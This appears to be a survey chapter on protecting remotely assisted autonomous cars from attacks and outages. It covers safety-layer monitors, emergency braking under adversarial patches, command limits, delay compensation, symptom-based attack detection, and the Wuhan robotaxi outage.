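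Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, apply this idea to obstacle detection. Their safety layer groups lidar points by a fixed geometric method instead of a neural network. Earlier work proved that the method detects any obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the method's settings. This determines how fast the car can safely go. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.3 metres, so that the method is certain to detect an obstacle 0.8 metres tall from 50 metres away. If the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it can stop within that distance from 20 metres per second:

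0.5 × 20 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 50 metres.

For an obstacle half a metre tall, the guaranteed distance is 20 metres and the highest safe speed is about 12 metres per second. A remote report of a clear road doesn't change either limit.

The new design gives the complex system a chance to correct itself:

1. The monitor checks whether the proposed action is safe.
2. If it is not, the monitor sends back the reason, such as an obstacle's position, and requests a new plan.
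3. If the new plan passes the check, the car follows it. Otherwise the safety layer brakes.

Every action the car takes has therefore either passed the check or come from the safety layer. To test the layer, Bansal and colleagues recorded a driving model's actions on an empty road in the CARLA simulator, then replayed them with an obstacle in the lane. This has the same effect as an attack that hides the obstacle. The driving model alone crashed in all ten runs. With the safety layer, the car never crashed but also never finished the route, because each run ended when the car stopped.

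When the obstacle was in the next lane, an older version of the safety layer finished only one run in ten because it braked needlessly. The new version finished seven in ten. It used lane positions from the driving model to detect that the obstacle was outside the car's path, and usually just released the throttle. In a separate simulator, where the planner could accept corrections from the monitor, the car got past an obstacle in its own lane in 29 of 39 runs.

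The use of lane positions could create a weakness under attack. The proof allows the safety layer to use an output of the driving model only if that output is independent of obstacle detection. This is a reasonable assumption for accidental faults, but an attacker who controls the camera stream or the server could falsify both. For that case the paper gives the probability of failure as

f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃.

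Here f₁ is the chance that false lane positions cause a failure by themselves, f₂ is the chance that a missed obstacle causes one when there is no safety layer, and f₃ is the chance that false lane positions mislead the safety layer. The added risk can be large, although Bansal and colleagues call it marginal. If f₁ is 0.1, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, the car fails 51% of the time, compared with 10% if the safety layer ignores the lane positions and 91% without one. A safety layer on a car that offloads should therefore not rely on data from the server.

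The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away, so it doesn't cover an attack on the lidar or a pedestrian stepping into the road. The safety layer doesn't protect against false obstacles either, because it can add braking but cannot cancel it.

### Emergency braking and limits on commands

There is more direct evidence on how automatic emergency braking performs under attack. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested it with OpenPilot in a simulator. They changed the software's outputs by amounts that earlier attacks had achieved, rather than showing patterns to the camera. One attack made the vehicle ahead seem 10 to 38 metres farther away, another altered the car's intended path, and a third did both. Without safeguards, every run ended in an accident.

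The table shows the share of accidents that each safeguard prevented. The simulated driver takes 2.5 seconds to react.

| Safeguard | False distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Emergency braking with attacked data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Driver | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and command limits | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, command limits and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

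The first two rows differ so much on false distance because the brake depends on the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. Suppose a car travelling at 22 metres per second is 20 metres behind one travelling at 13. The time to collision is 20 / 9 ≈ 2.2 seconds, and the simulation's rules trigger full braking. If the attack adds 38 metres to the distance, the calculated time is 58 / 9 ≈ 6.4 seconds and the system doesn't brake. An emergency brake on a car that offloads therefore needs its own sensor, such as radar, instead of distances from the server.

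Command limits block any command outside a fixed range, and in this case they blocked acceleration above 2 metres per second squared and braking harder than 3.5. Chen, Xiao and colleagues did not test them alone. Adding them to the driver made little difference against the single attacks, but the result against the combined attack was much worse, with the share falling from 69% to 38%. They blame emergency braking for overriding the driver's steering, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the share fell before they added emergency braking.

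Fixed limits on acceleration and braking slow the damage but may not prevent it. A car limited to accelerating at 2 metres per second squared can still gain 10 metres per second in five seconds. A braking limit also needs an exception for real emergencies, because a car travelling at 20 metres per second takes 57 metres to stop at 3.5 metres per second squared but only 25 metres at 8. The limit could apply to remote commands but not to the car's own emergency brake.

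A steering limit has to tighten with speed, because sideways acceleration is v² / r, where v is the speed and r the radius of the turn. To stay below 3 metres per second squared, a car needs a turning radius of at least 33 metres at 10 metres per second and 300 metres at 30 metres per second. Even a sideways acceleration of 1 metre per second squared moves the car two metres in two seconds, enough to leave its lane, so the car also needs an on-board check of its lane position.

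### Advice in place of commands

A designer can also restrict what a remote person or machine may ask the car to do. *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (The Star, 2026) reports that only Waymo's US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle, and only at 2 mph. A car travels 45 cm at that speed during a half-second delay, compared with 2.2 metres at the 10 mph that Tesla allows. These limits also restrict an intruder with a stolen staff account, if the car itself enforces them.

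Senator Markey's office (2026) found that each company decides for itself how much delay makes remote assistance unsafe, and announced that Markey would introduce legislation on the subject. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey also asked the federal road-safety agency to investigate.

Advice is safer than a command only if the car can recognise bad advice. The on-board software can compare a suggested path with the objects its sensors detect. Checking a claim about what a scene means, such as whether a school bus's stop sign applies, is harder, yet these are probably the questions a car most needs help with.

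*Waving the Double-Edged Sword* (Liu, Luo et al., 2023) proposes a similar division of responsibility. Cloud servers would train models and suggest routes across a city, roadside servers would coordinate nearby traffic, and each vehicle would remain responsible for avoiding collisions, even when the servers were unavailable. The paper does not test this design. The division would not prevent a false stop, because a car responsible for avoiding collisions has good reason to brake for a reported pedestrian.

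### Predicting through a delay

If a server does have to send driving commands, it can compensate for the delay by predicting where the car will be when they arrive. *Optimal Control Selection over the Edge-Cloud Continuum* (2025) describes a method of this kind:

1. The car sends its current state, such as its position and speed, with a record of the commands it has stored.
2. The server uses a model of the car to estimate its state now, because the message is already old, and then predicts a set number of steps ahead.
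3. From that predicted state, the server calculates a series of commands and sends them in one packet.

When a packet carries commands for several successive moments, the car can use the one for the current moment and keep the later ones in case the next packet is late. At ten commands a second, a packet of ten covers one second.

Beger, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Delay Compensation in Networked Predictive Control*, studied how long a delay such a system should cover. A short limit leaves the car without fresh feedback more often, while a long one makes it rely on less accurate predictions. They calculated the best limit from the known pattern of delays, and using it improved control in their simulations.

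On the San Francisco drive, a limit of half a second would have covered more than 90% of replies, but covering 99% would have required a limit of three seconds. Predictions that far ahead are poor. If the model leaves out a crosswind that accelerates the car sideways at 0.5 metres per second squared, the predicted position is wrong by 6 cm after half a second and by more than two metres after three seconds.

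Prediction works well when the delay stays within the planned range. *Safe Delay-Adaptive Control of Strict-Feedback Nonlinear Systems with Application in Vehicle Platooning* (2024) simulated a line of vehicles. Without delay compensation, the gaps between them swung widely, fell below the safety limit and never settled. With compensation, the following vehicles matched the leader's speed, even when the controller had to estimate the delay during the drive. *Platooning of Heterogeneous Vehicles with Actuation Delays* (2024) confirmed the principle on a real vehicle, but the delay came from the vehicle's own response to commands, not from a network.

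The car runs out of commands if the cloud's next reply takes longer to arrive than the current commands last. If the car has one second of commands left and the reply takes three seconds, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 40 metres without instructions. Repeating the last steering command would keep the car turning after a bend had ended, and centring the wheel partway through a bend would send it straight on. An on-board controller therefore has to take over before the commands run out.

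None of these studies included an attacker. An attacker who controls message timing can change the pattern of delays that the designer used to set the limit. Prediction also cannot reveal a pedestrian who stepped out after the camera took the image, and a prediction based on a false image will be false too.

### Recognising attacks by their symptoms

A runtime monitor checks the car's behaviour for signs that something is wrong. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, the robot-car study from Pomona, proposes using these signs to identify the attack and choose a response.

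| Symptoms | Likely attack | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Steady steering error, normal timing | Altered commands | Limit commands and how fast they change; authenticate them |
| Unsteady steering, slow processing, few frames | PGD | Stop the heavy processing; lower the image resolution; restart the perception software |
| Delays and few frames, little change in steering | Delayed or discarded frames | Discard old frames; give the control software priority |
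| Large steering error, normal timing, plausible false objects | Projected images | Compare with lidar or radar; check consistency between frames |

The team did not test any of these responses, and the symptoms are less distinctive than they appear in the table. A PGD perturbation prepared outside the car would leave the timing normal, so it would look more like altered commands or a projection. The steering error is also hard to measure on an unfamiliar road, because a monitor would first have to work out the correct steering.

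Chen, Xiao and colleagues did test a monitor under attack. A neural network predicts the correct pedal and steering commands from data that the attacker cannot alter. The monitor then adds up the differences between these predictions and OpenPilot's commands:

S_new = max(0, S_old + δ − b).

Here δ is the latest difference and b is an allowance for ordinary variation. When S exceeds a threshold, the network takes over the driving. With a threshold of 1, an allowance of 0.1 and a steady difference of 0.3, S grows by 0.2 at each step and passes the threshold on the sixth step. At 100 steps a second, this takes 60 ms. An attacker who keeps the difference below 0.1 never triggers the takeover.

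The monitor prevented only 23–40% of accidents. Under the false-distance attack, it cut forward collisions from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%, but the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 66% of runs, up from 17.5%. Detecting the attack was of limited use because the backup network that took over steered badly.

### Stopping as a last resort

If no controller can drive safely, the car has to stop. Where it stops matters because drivers behind need room to react and brake. A driver travelling at 30 metres per second who takes 2.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 140 metres to stop. At 13 metres per second, the same driver needs about 45 metres. Stopping in a traffic lane may be acceptable on a slow street but is dangerous on a fast road, especially just past a bend.

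An outage in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026 showed the danger on a large scale. It affected at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis, and many stopped in the middle of roads, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a car that halted on an elevated ring road, and videos of other stopped cars being hit from behind. Passengers could unlock the doors, but many thought it too dangerous to step out into moving traffic, Financial News (2026) reports. Police recorded no injuries. China later stopped issuing new robotaxi licences, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026).

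The police blamed a "system failure" and did not report an attack. But an attacker could cause a similar stoppage if cars stop whenever they lose contact with a server. Jamming a base station would stop the cars nearby, and flooding the central servers with traffic could stop the whole fleet. Oversensitive monitors would create the same weakness, because an attacker could stop cars just by imitating the symptoms of an attack.

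A lost connection alone should not make a car stop in its lane. A car with an adequate on-board system can slow down and drive to a safe parking place, or finish its trip if it never needed the server. A car that relies entirely on remote detection cannot do either, which is a strong argument for keeping a detector on board.

The backend's stop command also needs a safeguard, because an intruder could send it to every car at once. The car could treat the command as an instruction to park at the next safe place, and stop immediately only for dangers that its own sensors detect. But the operator could then not halt the fleet as quickly after discovering a fault in the driving software.
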